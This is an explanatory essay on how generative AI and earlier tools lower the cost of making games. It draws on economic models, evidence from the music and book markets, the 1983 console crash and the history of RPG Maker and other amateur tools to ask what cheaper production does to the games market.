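# Whether generative AI will make games easier to create, and what that does to the games market

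## What it takes to make a game and to sell one

Most video games now reach players through online stores such as Steam (the company Valve's store for PC games), itch.io and Apple's App Store. The biggest productions take 300 to 700 people three to five years, according to *Game Budgets*, a university course page from UMBC. At the smallest scale, one or two people, known as independent or indie developers, make a game at home and upload it to the same stores.

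Since the 1980s, a series of tools has made small games cheaper to produce, and the market has grown. Generative AI, meaning models that produce code, images, sound or text on request, is now cutting the cost again. People in the industry disagree about whether this will affect the market as the earlier cuts did, and much depends on which costs AI removes.

### What goes into a game

A small commercial game needs an idea, a design, code, art, sound, planning and testing. Design means setting the rules, levels and difficulty, and code implements the rules. Planning means deciding what to build first and what to drop when time runs short. A studio divides this work among many jobs. Casual Effects' *Budget Worksheet*, a blank form for pricing a project, has separate lines for concept, model, texture and animation artists, for engine, tools and gameplay programmers, and for designers, a script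 writer, an audio developer, producers and testers. A two-person team does all of this work itself or buys parts of it from others.

Game art takes longer to make than outsiders tend to expect. In PC Gamer's *Tim Sweeney on the future of games* (2026), Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, which makes Unreal Engine, described how artists worked in 2021. An artist made a rough 3D model, textured it, added detail, refined the texture and handed the result to a rigger, who added the joints that let it move. Sweeney thinks artists spent only a fraction of those hours on creative choices and much of the rest moving polygons around.

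The inputs also interfere with one another. Dunk Dunk, a basketball game that took seven years to go from hobby project to release, went through three complete changes of art, its developers recall in Unity's *Dunk Dunk devs on their 7-year journey*. Players could not tell where the ball would connect with the original tall characters, so the developers made them small and chunky. The game then played well, but people lost track of which team they were on, so the developers redrew everything again.

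Selling a game takes separate work, which Casual Effects' form leaves out. The first requirement is permission to publish. Before online stores, that meant finding a publisher. On Steam, it has meant paying a $100 fee since 2017, according to *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (Madanamootoo and Alla, 2026). Valve shows little interest in tightening this rule. It concedes that Steam has a problem with AI "slop" and clones (games that copy another game closely enough to compete for its buyers), but says it does not want to police developers' choice of tools, according to PC Gamer's *Valve admits Steam has an AI slop and cloning problem*.

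Next, players have to find the game. The industry uses the word "discoverability" for how easily players come across a game they would like. Steam users can save an upcoming game to a wishlist, and developers watch the number of saves to gauge demand. Finally, someone has to pay for the game, which competes with everything that player already owns. Sweeney gives the example of a 100-person start-up whose game must appeal to players who also have Fortnite, on which Epic has spent billions.

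### A budget for two people

Suppose two people work on a game for a year. Mike Crassweller, a product manager at Forward Game Studios, estimates the cost of a small team by multiplying an average salary of $60,000 by 1.35, Game World Observer reports. That comes to $6,750 per person per month, which is modest. UMBC's rule of thumb, $100,000 for three people over three months, works out at about $11,000 per person per month. The split between the lines below is invented for illustration, and real games vary a great deal.

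| Input | Months of work | Labour | Bought in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idea and design | 3 | $20,250 | |
| Code | 8 | $54,000 | |
| Art | 6 | $40,500 | $5,000 |
| Sound | 1 | $6,750 | $3,000 |
| Planning and business | 2 | $13,500 | |
| Testing | 2 | $13,500 | |
| Selling (store page, trailer, advertising, fee) | 2 | $13,500 | $10,100 |
| Total | 24 | $162,000 | $18,100 |

The whole comes to $180,100, and 90% of it is the two people's time. For scale, Angry Birds reportedly cost $140,000 to produce, a figure that Pichlmair, in *Indie Project Budgets*, passes on. If the game sells for $10 and the store keeps 30%, the makers get $7 a copy and need to sell about 25,700 copies to break even. (Thirty per cent is Apple's full rate; Outlook Respawn, an Indian games site, notes that most indie developers qualify for 15%.)

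Many developers do not count their own time as a cost. Positech's *A video game budget breakdown* (2016) sets out the costs of the strategy game Gratuitous Space Battles 2 but leaves out the owner's coding, because he found it hard to put a price on his own hours. One reader replied that a whole Steam game had cost about $260, also without coding time. Another called the omission ridiculous. If only cash costs are counted, the game in the table breaks even at about 2,600 copies, a tenth of the full figure. That gap probably explains much of why people keep releasing games that never pay them a wage. They still need money to live on, and one developer in GamesIndustry.biz's *The hidden costs of indie game development* recalls that both members of the team had day jobs while they programmed the foundations of their games.

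Tools hardly appear in the table because good ones are now free or cheap. Outlook Respawn finds that for a solo developer spending six months on a mobile game, the total cost depends almost entirely on marketing. A barrier to entry is any required cost, skill or permission that keeps someone from making or selling a game. For a game of this size, the main barriers today are skill and months of unpaid work.

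### What each tool takes out of the budget

The eight months for code already assume the use of a game engine, software that provides the graphics, physics, input and sound code most games share. In Casual Effects' form, an engine removes the need for engine programmers and many of the tools programmers, but not for gameplay programmers. An authoring tool such as RPG Maker, often designed for one genre, also supplies that genre's usual rules, so people can make games with little or no programming. This removes most of the coding work if they want the kind of game the tool is for.

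A coding agent is an AI model that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little human help. It can take on the coding that developers still have to do when they use a game engine. In Sweeney's example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, finds a bug that a programmer would have spent an hour hunting, and the programmer fixes it in five minutes. If an agent halved the coding time, the two developers would save four months and $27,000, or 15% of the budget. If it did all the coding, the other work would still take 16 of the 24 months.

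Agents have begun to reach the other lines too. Unreal Engine 5.8, released in June 2026, lets outside AI models operate the engine directly. Engadget's *Epic Games details how it's embracing generative AI in Unreal Engine* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Claude Code furnished a living room with objects from a library. Unity, which makes a rival engine of the same name, launched Unity Spark in October 2026. Spark builds a working prototype from a written prompt and ready-made parts from Unity's store. The reporter in GamesRadar+'s *Asking the AI to reproduce a game that has already been made* expected at least an asset flip, a game assembled from bought or free parts with little added work. Sweeney sees a use for AI art in supplying what such libraries lack. A studio can buy a flower pot or scan a real one, but "you can't scan an alien".

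World models generate an explorable scene frame by frame as the player moves, replacing the engine, code and art for that scene. Craig explains in *Take-Two CEO dismisses idea that AI can create games* that Google's Project Genie makes interactive 3D environments from simple text and image prompts. Developers still have to pay for design, testing and selling. Google has also said that it did not create Genie as a tool for making games, according to Wccftech's *Take-Two Boss Says GenAI/AI Tools “May Help You Create Assets*.

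End-to-end game generation would go furthest, with AI doing all the production work to turn a description into a complete, playable game. Dean (2026) reported in October, in *This game was made with AI in 30 minutes*, that Yuji Horii, the creator of Dragon Quest, had made a game with AI in half an hour, and asked whether it was any good. If the result were good enough to sell, 22 of the 24 months would no longer be needed.

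### Two expectations

One camp expects AI to repeat what engines did, and Sweeney has held this view the longest. When Epic dropped Unreal's upfront price in March 2015, he told Fortune (2015) that the company had decided to "eliminate all the barriers to entry", and Epic's president pointed to the many projects with teams of one or two people. Gamepressure's *I think that's a good thing* reports Sweeney's 2025 argument that every big advance in game technology had brought new genres, as 3D graphics brought the 3D shooter, and that AI would too. By June 2026 he was calling AI tools "a great equalizer" for teams competing with giants. He also expects some low-quality content, which he compares to the asset flips of earlier years, according to Digital Citizen's *Tim Sweeney Says Unreal Engine AI Tools Could Create Low Quality Content*.

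Matt Bromberg, Unity's chief executive, made the case more boldly in February 2026. He told investors that AI inside Unity would "lower the barrier to entry" and open game-making to people who cannot code, in remarks quoted in GamingOnLinux's *Unity CEO says an upcoming beta will allow people to prompt full* (2026). He also forecast "tens of millions" of new creators, as WN Hub's *Unity AI will enable developers to create "full-fledged casual games* reports. Both men sell engines and benefit when more people make games. Bromberg's statement with Unity's first-quarter results (Unity, 2026) credits "more games, more creators" for part of the company's growth.

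Strauss Zelnick, who runs Take-Two, the publisher of Grand Theft Auto, takes a less generous view of the same history. In March 2026 he said that existing technology already yields thousands of games a year, but most hits come from large companies. AI "may help you create assets, but that won't help you create hits", he says in Video Games Chronicle's *Take-Two CEO says it’s ‘laughable’ to say AI like Google Project Genie*. He was answering investors who saw Genie as a threat to publishers like his, so he too had an incentive to play it down.

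The other camp thinks that end-to-end generation differs in kind from engines. Engines let developers do more in a month, but every game still took months of work, which limited how many could appear. Our two developers ship one game a year. If the labour halved, they could ship two. If each game took them a day, they could ship about 250, and the only remaining limits would be the store's rules and players' time. Each game would need far fewer sales to pay for itself but would compete with far more games for them.

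In July 2026, Mat Piscatella, an analyst at the market-research firm Circana, responded to a report that vibe coding (making software by describing it to an AI model, without writing or closely reading the code) could copy an existing game in a few dozen hours. "Good games will get cloned and buried," he wrote in a post quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Good games will get cloned and buried*. He expected a massive increase in daily releases, with players retreating to franchises they already trust. He offered this as a rebuttal to anyone who thinks cheaper development will help the market. A Valve veteran quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Valve veteran says Steam is "overwhelmed with slop and AI crap"* fears that PC games will come to resemble mobile games.

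In the same month, Sulka Haro, a former developer of the online world Habbo Hotel, concluded from a study of about 53,600 Steam releases that AI "lowers the barrier not just to make a game but to make several". But of the publishers in his data that had released any game with an AI disclosure (a notice on its Steam page that it contains AI-generated content), 89% had released exactly one, according to GamesRadar+'s *Half of all games released on Steam will use AI by 2028*. So one person making many games with AI was still unusual in mid-2026, though many newcomers releasing one game each can also fill a store.

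This disagreement is partly about the technology. Sweeney said in June 2026 that nobody expects a "prompt-to-game" tool to work soon, and his optimism assumes a human team with better tools. The director of Clair Obscur: Expedition 33 thinks developers will eventually make a game in five seconds from a prompt, and hopes that such games will be bad, according to GamesRadar+'s *Clair Obscur*. The second camp's argument is much weaker for now if Sweeney is right about the tools. If he is wrong, we can learn much less from the record of engines.

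### The argument from precedent, in three waves

Madanamootoo and Alla give the most developed scholarly account of this precedent. They argue that technology has opened up game-making in waves, and that each wave removed one barrier and exposed the next.

The first wave of change, from about 2008 to 2012, was in distribution. Steam and the online stores of the Xbox and PlayStation consoles let developers sell games without a publisher, and teams of one to three people reached the mainstream with Braid, Super Meat Boy and Minecraft. Engines were still priced for studios. That changed in the second wave, from about 2013 to 2020, when Unity offered a free tier, Unreal switched to taking a share of revenue, and GameMaker, Godot and itch.io served people with no budget. These developers still had to plan and run a production, which studios pay a producer to do. One paper argues that AI is now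 removing that barrier in a third wave that began in 2023.

The first author, Brian Dean Madanamootoo, has a commercial interest in the third step. He co-founded Gamers Home, a platform whose AI "producer" turns a design brief into a production plan, and the paper's main evidence comes from that platform's logs. The paper declares the conflict and adds public Steam data as a check. Across 40 logged runs, the system took about five minutes on average to write a plan, at a cost of $0.27 to $0.58 per plan. The authors compare that cost with $2,400 to $4,800 for one or two weeks of an American producer's time.

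That ratio is huge, but it applies to a small part of the work. Planning and business take two of the 24 months in the table, and writing the plan is only part of that. The paper also acknowledges that a two-person team would never have hired the producer. It did not test whether the plans were any good, and users called the generated tasks "good but generic". The larger savings probably lie in code and art, which together take 14 months and which the paper assigns to an earlier stage of generative AI. *Generative AI in Game Development* (2025), a synthesis of qualitative studies, is more cautious across the whole range of uses. It finds that AI lowers entry barriers, but that people keep using it only where they have the expertise and where it fits the way they already work.

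The scheme holds up better as a description of what happens after a barrier falls. In the first wave, online stores displaced the retail shelf. In the second, Valve stopped selecting games through its Greenlight programme and let in anyone who paid the $100. According to the paper, the third wave exposes the problem of discovery. Unlike optimists who cite the same history, the paper predicts structural oversupply, followed by some new way of getting games to players, and says the typical maker may end up worse off.

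They point to demand, citing figures that show a smaller share of people in the eight largest markets play games now than before the pandemic. Sweeney, though optimistic, makes a similar point. He recalls that from the 1980s on, costs rose with each generation of hardware, but the number of players often doubled or more. He thinks there are now no new players left to win, and "the market is not going to grow". The earlier waves arrived while the audience was still growing, and neither Sweeney nor the two authors expect such growth to help this one.

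## What economics predicts when games become cheap to make

Economists have long studied what happens when creative work gets cheaper to produce, mostly in music and books. Four of their models are relevant to games and cover how revenue divides among makers, whether more attempts produce better work, how buyers find that work, and what happens when buyers cannot judge quality before they pay.

One invented store can illustrate all of them. Its customers' spending brings developers $180 million a year after the store's cut. Each game costs $180,000 to make, about the full cost of the two-person game budgeted above, and brings in $7 a copy. AI then cuts the cost of making a game to $18,000.

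### Free entry

If n games share total developer revenue of S, the average game earns S/n. If each game costs F to make, the average maker makes a profit as long as S/n is higher than F, and more people start making games. Entry stops when average revenue per game falls to F, at n = S/F.

At the old cost, the store holds $180 million ÷ $180,000 = 1,000 games, each selling about 25,700 copies. At the new cost, the number of games rises to 10,000, each earning $18,000 from about 2,570 copies. Developers as a group are no better off, because they still spend the whole $180 million on making games. A developer who gets the cheap tools a year early does very well that year. Average revenue per game would hold steady only if players spent ten times as much.

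The formula probably overstates the rush. For developers who count only the cash they spend and not their own labour, the two-person game already cost just $18,100. AI that saves labour lets them finish more games but hardly changes how much cash they have to risk.

Developers also have some idea which games will sell, so they make the most promising ones first. Entry stops when the next game would earn less than it costs, though the average game still earns more than that next game would. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, estimated this effect for music, where the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008 even as revenue collapsed. In their model of the American market, the least promising song released in 2011 was expected to earn about $19 in its first year. If only the most promising third had been released,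 the least promising of those would have been expected to earn about $1,800. So the cost of a release had to fall nearly a hundredfold to triple the number of songs.

Nobody knows whether games would respond at the same rate, but if they did, a tenfold fall in cost would take the store from 1,000 games to only about 1,700. The gap between 1,700 and 10,000 gives a rough idea of how much depends on whether makers can tell in advance that a game will flop.

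The most direct test with AI comes from books. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines daily Amazon sales data with AI-detector results for the full texts of 14,419 self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. Over three years, the number of titles selling in a quarter rose 19.2-fold and revenue rose 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling title fell by more than half.

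That comparison overstates the support for the model. The sample contains no books from before 2023, so the early quarters include only new releases, while later quarters include many books past the months when they sold best. A fairer measure is each book's revenue up to 90 days after release. Average revenue on this measure fell in six of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. It fell in seven of eight for books with no detected AI text, so the decline was not just due to low-earning AI books pulling down the average. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where AI use began latest and was lowest, and where revenue per book without AI text rose by 35%. The evidence is observational, and revenue per book rose in 2024 before it fell. Still, free entry would produce this pattern of larger declines in genres with more AI.

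Subscriptions seem to make dilution worse. The sales lead of books without AI text over AI-heavy ones was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres with many titles in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library. Subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unknown book, whereas players on Steam mostly buy games one at a time, so dilution may be milder there.

Part of the growth in books came from authors publishing faster. Of 385 authors who kept publishing books with substantial AI text, 287 increased their monthly output after their first such book. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a romance writer who reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold roughly 50,000 copies. At about 250 copies a title, this can be profitable only if each book costs almost nothing to produce.

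### More draws, and sometimes a better best game

Lower revenue per game is bad for makers, but players care more about whether any of the extra games are good, which is hard to predict in creative work. One simple model treats each game's quality as a random draw from a normal distribution. If a store grows from 1,000 games to 10,000, the quality of its best game rises, on average, from about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean to about 3.85. If "very good" means at least two standard deviations above the mean, the number of very good games rises from about 23 to about 228.

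This assumes that newcomers are as good as existing developers. Tools that open game-making to people who couldn't do it before may well bring in less skilled developers. The table shows what happens to the store if the quality of the 9,000 new games follows a bell curve with the same spread as the old one but a lower average. Quality is measured in standard deviations from the old average.

| Games in the store | Expected best game | Very good games |
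| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 old games only | 3.24 | 23 |
| Plus 9,000 equally good on average | 3.85 | 228 |
| Plus 9,000 averaging 0.5 lower | 3.47 | 79 |
| Plus 9,000 averaging 1 lower | 3.29 | 35 |
| Plus 9,000 averaging 2 lower | 3.24 | 23 |

If the new games are on average one standard deviation worse than existing ones, the store has ten times as many games, but its best game is hardly better than before. If they are two standard deviations worse, players would notice no improvement. A narrower spread in the new games' quality would have a similar effect, because uniformly competent games include few standouts.

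Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated the value of this unpredictability in music, using digital sales from 17 countries to measure how much listeners valued each song. They tried to forecast the appeal of new American releases in 2011 from what a record label might know, such as the artist's age, past sales and label. The forecast explained about a third of the variation. They then calculated what listeners would lose if two thirds of the new songs were missing from the market. Removing the songs with the lowest forecasts would cost listeners $10.09 million, nearly 20 times the $0.51 million cost of removing the songs that turned out least popular, because some songs with low forecasts became hits.

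The ratio depends heavily on how accurate the forecasts are. It fell to about 7.6 when the economists improved the forecast so that it explained 43% of the variation. Cheap entry also made listeners only slightly better off. The total benefit, including that from earlier years' extra releases, was about $43 million in a year when Americans spent $7 billion on recorded music.

Digitisation mostly made music cheaper to record and distribute, and did little to change who could write a good song. AI may change the quality of the work. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) tested this on Amazon ebooks in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*. New titles rose from roughly 100,000 a month before language models to more than 300,000 at the peak in late 2025. They sampled 331,360 of the ten million ebooks released between 2020 and 2025, and used the number of reader ratings to measure appeal.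 They also ran an AI detector on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of the sampled books. The share with detected AI text was close to zero through 2022 and passed 60% during 2025.

The AI books drew about 61% fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month. Most of this gap arose because the people using AI tended to be new or less successful authors. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, 35% to 40% of the gap remained.

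The effect on the best books looks like the lower half of the table. In categories where releases grew faster, the top 200 new books each month were no more popular than before, but the books ranked below them were more popular than those that previously held the same ranks.

By the May 2026 estimate, AI books raised readers' consumer surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay, by 0.44% in 2023, 3.26% in 2024 and 7.23% in 2025. The 2025 figure ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how readily readers swap one book for another.

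The estimate has fallen between versions of the paper. The January 2026 version, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, projected an eventual gain of a quarter to a half. The latest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel 2026), describes the gain only as modest. The two estimates are not quite comparable, because the earlier one was for a market in which AI had been in use for years, but the drop is still large.

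It could also grow again. The gap between AI books and others narrowed every year from 2023 to 2025, even for the same author, apparently because the models were improving. Chakrabarty and colleagues found a similar trend in sales. Books with substantial AI text rose from almost none of the sales in their sample in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. One of them sold 80,431 copies and took in $643,000. Books with substantial AI text make up 20% of all titles, but still only 10% of the top-selling 5%.

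A deeper problem with these surplus figures is that the simplest version of the calculation can't show a loss from adding books. In that version, the value of a set of books is proportional to ln(1 + Σe^δ), where δ is the appeal of each book and Σ adds up all the books. Since e^δ is always positive, adding a book always raises the total, however bad the book is. This is because readers in the model know every book on offer and choose among them without effort. Conversable Economist's *how is ai affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026), a blog post on the study, makes this condition explicit by saying that a wider choice of middling books is a modest gain if people can easily ignore the bad ones.

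### When players can only try a few

Suppose instead that a player has time to try k of the store's n games and picks them at random. The chance that the best game is among them is k/n. For a player who tries 20 games, that chance is 2% in a store of 1,000 games and 0.2% in a store of 10,000.

Missing the single best game may not matter much if plenty of others are nearly as good. But if the newcomers average half a standard deviation worse, very good games drop from 2.3% of the store to 0.8%, and the chance of finding at least one in 20 blind tries falls from 37% to 15%. A player with perfect information would benefit, because the best game in the store improves from 3.24 to 3.47. Whether the extra games help or harm a player therefore depends entirely on how well the store, reviewers and friends sort the games.

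A store could protect players who choose blindly by hiding every new game, but then nobody would find the 56 or so very good ones. Identifying those takes information, which usually comes from people who play unknown games and report back. If the number of games rises tenfold and the number of players stays the same, players need more help choosing, but each game gets a tenth as many of these early players, so the good ones are harder to identify.

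The music market has already coped with a surge in new releases. Waldfogel (2015), in *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products*, examined whether internet radio and online reviewers had given listeners new ways to find music as releases multiplied. Aguiar and Waldfogel report that new artists and independent labels took a growing share of the best-sellers, which would have been very unlikely if the extra releases had made them too hard to find.

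AI music is a harder test because it arrives much faster. Deezer, a French streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). On peak days in 2026 they made up more than half of all new deliveries, yet they accounted for only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks were faked to collect royalties. At that rate, real listening to AI tracks would be less than half a percent of all streams.

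AI music's low share of streams on Deezer is better evidence of what a store can do by sorting aggressively than of what listeners want. Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so few people come across them by chance. In July it also said it would delete AI tracks that nobody had streamed for at least six months (*AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*, 2026).

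Evidence from other services suggests the opposite. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. One track is a low threshold, and Deezer sells its detection technology to other companies, so it benefits from making the problem look large. Even so, 74% of the streaming users surveyed thought they had none. In an earlier blind test with two AI songs and one human song, 97% of people could not tell which was which.

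### The market for lemons

When buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, the harm can go beyond wasted time. George Akerlof showed why in a 1970 paper on used cars, "The Market for 'Lemons'". A lemon is a car that turns out to be bad, and only the seller knows which cars are lemons.

To apply the argument to games, suppose a good game is worth $14 to a player, a bad one is worth $1, and makers of good games need to charge $10 a copy to cover their costs. A player who cannot tell the games apart will pay only what the average game is worth. If 80% of games are good, that is $11.40, and the makers of good games survive. If half are good, it is $7.50, so makers of good games lose money and stop, leaving only bad games, which sell for $1. This happens whenever the share of good games is below about 69%, even though every player would pay $10 for a game they knew was good.

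In the invented store, suppose that 800 of the 1,000 old games are good but only 900 of the 9,000 new ones are. Good games are now 17% of the total, and players will pay $3.21 a copy. Makers of good games still need $10 a copy, because their costs have fallen to a tenth but free entry has also cut the number of copies they sell to a tenth.

Buyers and sellers have ways to avoid this outcome, such as the guarantees and brand names Akerlof pointed to. If players retreat to franchises they already trust, as Piscatella expects, they will be relying on brand names, which will hurt unknown developers.

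### The American console crash of 1983

The games industry has had one collapse that resembles the kind Akerlof described. US home video game revenue fell almost 97%, from a peak of about $3.2 billion in 1983 to around $100 million by 1985.

It began with the loss of a barrier to entry, which was permission rather than cost. Until 1979, each console maker published all the games for its own machine. Then four Atari programmers who wanted public credit and a share of sales left to found Activision, and worked out how to make cartridges for Atari's console. Atari sued and in 1982 settled for royalties, which confirmed that outsiders could sell games for its machine. That same year, Activision released Pitfall!, which sold more than four million copies.

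Investors wanted more companies like Activision. David Crane, one of its founders, remembers the number of outside developers at the industry's trade show rising from 3 to 30 from one show to the next. About 100 Atari games were on the market in June 1982, and more than 400 by December. Many of the new companies had no experienced programmers, and Crane called their products "the worst games you can imagine".

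Game companies also made far too many cartridges in 1982. Activision's Jim Levy estimated that year's total demand at around 60 million. Atari alone produced about that number, and at least 50 other companies produced one or two million each, for a total of 110 to 160 million. In the free-entry model, people stop entering once the average game only breaks even, but in 1982 each company had to order its stock before it could see what the others had ordered.

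Shops ran out of room for unsold games and tried to return them. The new publishers had no cash for refunds and no better games to offer in exchange, and many closed. Shops then cut the price of the unsold games from $35 to $5. Buyers who knew little about the games bought the cheap ones, and by June 1983 rushed, low-budget titles had replaced much of the market for full-price games. Activision, which made some of the best cartridges, shrank and turned to home computers. This was Akerlof's pattern, with bad games pulling down the price and a good maker leaving.

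People have blamed the crash on bad games, overproduction and home computers. The timing suggests that overproduction triggered it. A Goldman Sachs analyst said in 1983 that demand had doubled in a year while output had grown by 175%, so players had not yet lost interest. Atari, like the newcomers, was left with unsold games. Its warehouses filled with copies of Pac-Man and E.T., and it buried much of its excess stock in a New Mexico landfill.

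The slump probably spread to good games because shoppers could not tell them from bad ones by the box, so they had little reason to pay $35 for a game when similar-looking ones cost $5.

Home computers took customers away from consoles. The Commodore 64, which did much more than play games, fell to $300 in June 1983 and to $199 in some shops. But Atari had already missed its sales target for Christmas 1982. Families also still bought machines that only played games, as Nintendo showed by selling them one from October 1985, when computers were cheap and common.

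Nintendo restored the barrier to entry with a lockout chip in its console, the Nintendo Entertainment System, which blocked any cartridge without a matching chip. Outside companies needed a licence, could generally release no more than five games a year, and had to buy their cartridges from Nintendo. Atari Games got round the chip using source code it had improperly obtained from the US Copyright Office, and an appeals court ruled against it in 1992. Nintendo's success does not show whether bad games or too many cartridges caused the crash, because its rules limited both.

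### Online stores, refunds and the makers who stay

The 1983 chain of events is unlikely to repeat, even if far more games fail, because it depended on physical stock. An unsold download takes up no shelf space, and no shop has to return it or dump it at a seventh of its price. If 9,000 games fail on an online store, their makers lose time and money but owe retailers no refunds. Developers can still cut their prices to almost nothing, and some will, but the need to clear unsold stock won't force them all to do it in the same month.

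Refunds also weaken the lemons problem. Steam generally refunds buyers who ask within 14 days and have played for less than two hours. A player in the invented store can then buy an unknown game for $10 and return it if it is bad, so makers of good games can keep charging what they need. The player still has to spend time searching. When 17% of games are good, finding one takes about six tries on average, or up to 12 hours of play. Refunds also work less well for games whose faults appear only after the second hour.

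The book market is one place to check whether good makers leave when buyers cannot tell what they are getting. Amazon requires authors to declare AI-generated content but does not tell readers, and none of the novels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample disclosed whether they contained any. Even so, established authors have kept publishing. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were publishing before language models arrived have released more books since 2024, and that the number and popularity of books without detected AI text held steady. Falling revenue per book may still drive some established authors out, since authors can take years to give up.

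Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied an online marketplace for images and found that AI work crowded out images made without it, though the quality and variety of the images on sale rose. One stock photo of a handshake can easily replace another, but a reader who likes a novelist usually wants that novelist's next book. Games fall throughout the range between these cases, and simple games that resemble many others are probably the most likely to be crowded out.

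## RPG Maker, other amateur authoring tools, and itch.io

Amateurs have never fitted the free-entry model well. The model assumes that people stop making games when it no longer pays, but many amateurs never expected to earn anything. They have had authoring tools since the 1980s, and since 2013 they have had itch.io, a store that charges nothing to list a game.

### Forty years of tools for people who don't program

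Bill Budge's Pinball Construction Set, which Electronic Arts published in 1983, let users make pinball tables but no other kind of game. They started with a blank table, dragged flippers, bumpers and other parts into place, set the scores and played the result, while Budge's code calculated how the ball moved. They could also save a table to a disk and give it to a friend who did not own the program.

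Later tools struck different bargains between ease and range.

| Tool | First release | Supplied ready-made | Left to the maker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pinball Construction Set | 1983 | Ball physics, table parts, scoring | Layout, score values, decoration |
| RPG Maker | 1992 | Map editor, combat, menus, saving, stock art and music | Story, maps, characters, difficulty |
| Flash | 1996 | Drawing and animation tools, playback in a web browser | The game's rules, written as code |
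| GameMaker | 1999 | 2D display, collisions, drag-and-drop commands | Rules, levels, art, sound |
| Twine | 2009 | Linked passages of text, exported as a web page | The writing |

Flash was animation software, and anyone making a game with it had to program the rules. Its main advantage was distribution, because people could play in a browser, and sites such as Newgrounds offered many free games. Super Meat Boy, one of the first indie hits, grew out of a Flash game. But Flash games depended on Adobe's plug-in. Adobe ended support for it in 2020, browsers dropped it, and old Flash games now need an emulator.

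The Dutch computer scientist Mark Overmars started GameMaker. Beginners can drag commands into order, and more experienced users can write code. Hotline Miami, Undertale and the first version of Spelunky were made with GameMaker. Twine requires the least technical skill of these tools. Its users write passages of text and link them so that the player's choices determine how the story unfolds.

Japan had a similar range of tools. *Dezaemon, RPG Maker, NScripter* compares three from the 1990s, one for shoot-'em-ups, one for role-playing games and one for visual novels, which are illustrated stories told mostly through text.

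### Making a small game in RPG Maker

In a role-playing game, or RPG, the player leads characters through a story, and the characters grow stronger by fighting. RPG Maker supplies the parts that most Japanese RPGs of the early 1990s shared. The 2012 English version, RPG Maker VX Ace, comes with a map editor, a database, an event system and a character generator, according to its Steam page.

Suppose a beginner wants to make a game with a village, a locked cave and a monster. They start in the map editor, where they paint the village from a palette of square tiles showing grass, water, walls and roofs. The stock tiles are already set up so that a hero can walk on grass but not through walls.

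The maker then adds events, things on the map that react to the player. To make a villager talk, the maker places a figure and picks the "Show Text" command from a menu. A treasure chest needs two commands, one that gives the player a key and one that flips a switch so the chest stays open. The cave door needs a condition. If the player has the key, the game moves the hero to the cave map. Otherwise, it displays a message that the door is locked.

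The maker enters the monster in the database, a set of forms for heroes, enemies, weapons and spells. In VX Ace, an ordinary attack does damage equal to four times the attacker's attack score minus twice the defender's defence score, with some random variation. A hero with an attack of 20 does about 80 − 20 = 60 damage to a bat with a defence of 10, so a bat with 200 health usually dies after four hits. If the fight is too easy, the maker changes one of these numbers. RPG Maker handles the turns, menus and animations. The maker then puts the hero on a starting tile and plays the game.

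*Possibilities of Non-Commercial Games* (Ito, 2005) found that making a bare-bones game with the 2000 edition of RPG Maker takes less than five minutes, much of it spent waiting for the program to start. But a medium-length game took its maker at least a few months, and a large one a year or more. One amateur reported spending 100 hours on a medium-sized game, or 50 evenings at two hours each. RPG Maker removes most of the programming, but somebody still has to draw the maps, write the dialogue and test every fight. Omori, an RPG Maker game, raised money on Kickstarter in 2014 and came out in December 2020.

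### Japanese amateurs and their contests

ASCII, the company behind RPG Maker, published computer magazines whose readers sent in their own programs, many of them games. It made sense for the company to sell those readers tools and then print or distribute what they made. By August 2005, ASCII and its successor had sold more than two million copies of the RPG Maker series.

The company also ran contests, including a standing competition in the magazine TechWin, which put the winners on its cover CD. The company's top prize was ten million yen, or about $100,000. A good amateur could earn more from a prize than many small commercial games earn from sales, though very few of the makers Ito studied gave money as a reason for starting.

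Ito's evidence comes from 102 makers who had posted answers to the same hundred questions on their own websites. About a fifth were under 16, and five were under 12. These proportions are rough, because the sample was self-selected and some respondents were joking (one gave her age as 15 and her occupation as housewife). The makers' motives are more informative. Some had stories to tell and found a game easier to make than a novel. Others had finished a game they loved and built something like it to make the experience last. *Playing RPG Maker* (Hurel, 2016) treats amateur game design as a form of play, which fits these answers well.

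Even this small scene produced more games than anyone could play. Ito estimated that a few hundred people were actively making games, and pointed out that one game a year from each would already be more than any player had time for. Volunteers sorted through them by reviewing free games, often harshly, in a thread on the huge message board 2channel, and somebody else built a website that classified the reviews. Players also acted as unpaid testers by reporting bugs. This all worked without a store, but the community had to be small enough for its members to read one another's recommendations.

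The best-known RPG Maker game is Yume Nikki, which an anonymous developer called Kikiyama released free in 2004. The player wanders through a girl's dreams, with almost no combat and no explanation. It helped to start a line of RPG Maker horror games, according to PC Gamer's *The secret history of underdog game engine RPG Maker*. Corpse Party and Ao Oni, from the same tradition, later grew into commercial franchises with adaptations in other media. To the Moon (2011), made in Canada, was sold commercially from the start. It is about two doctors who alter a dying man's memories, and it also has hardly any combat. These games succeeded mostly by leaving out the combat system that is built into RPG Maker.

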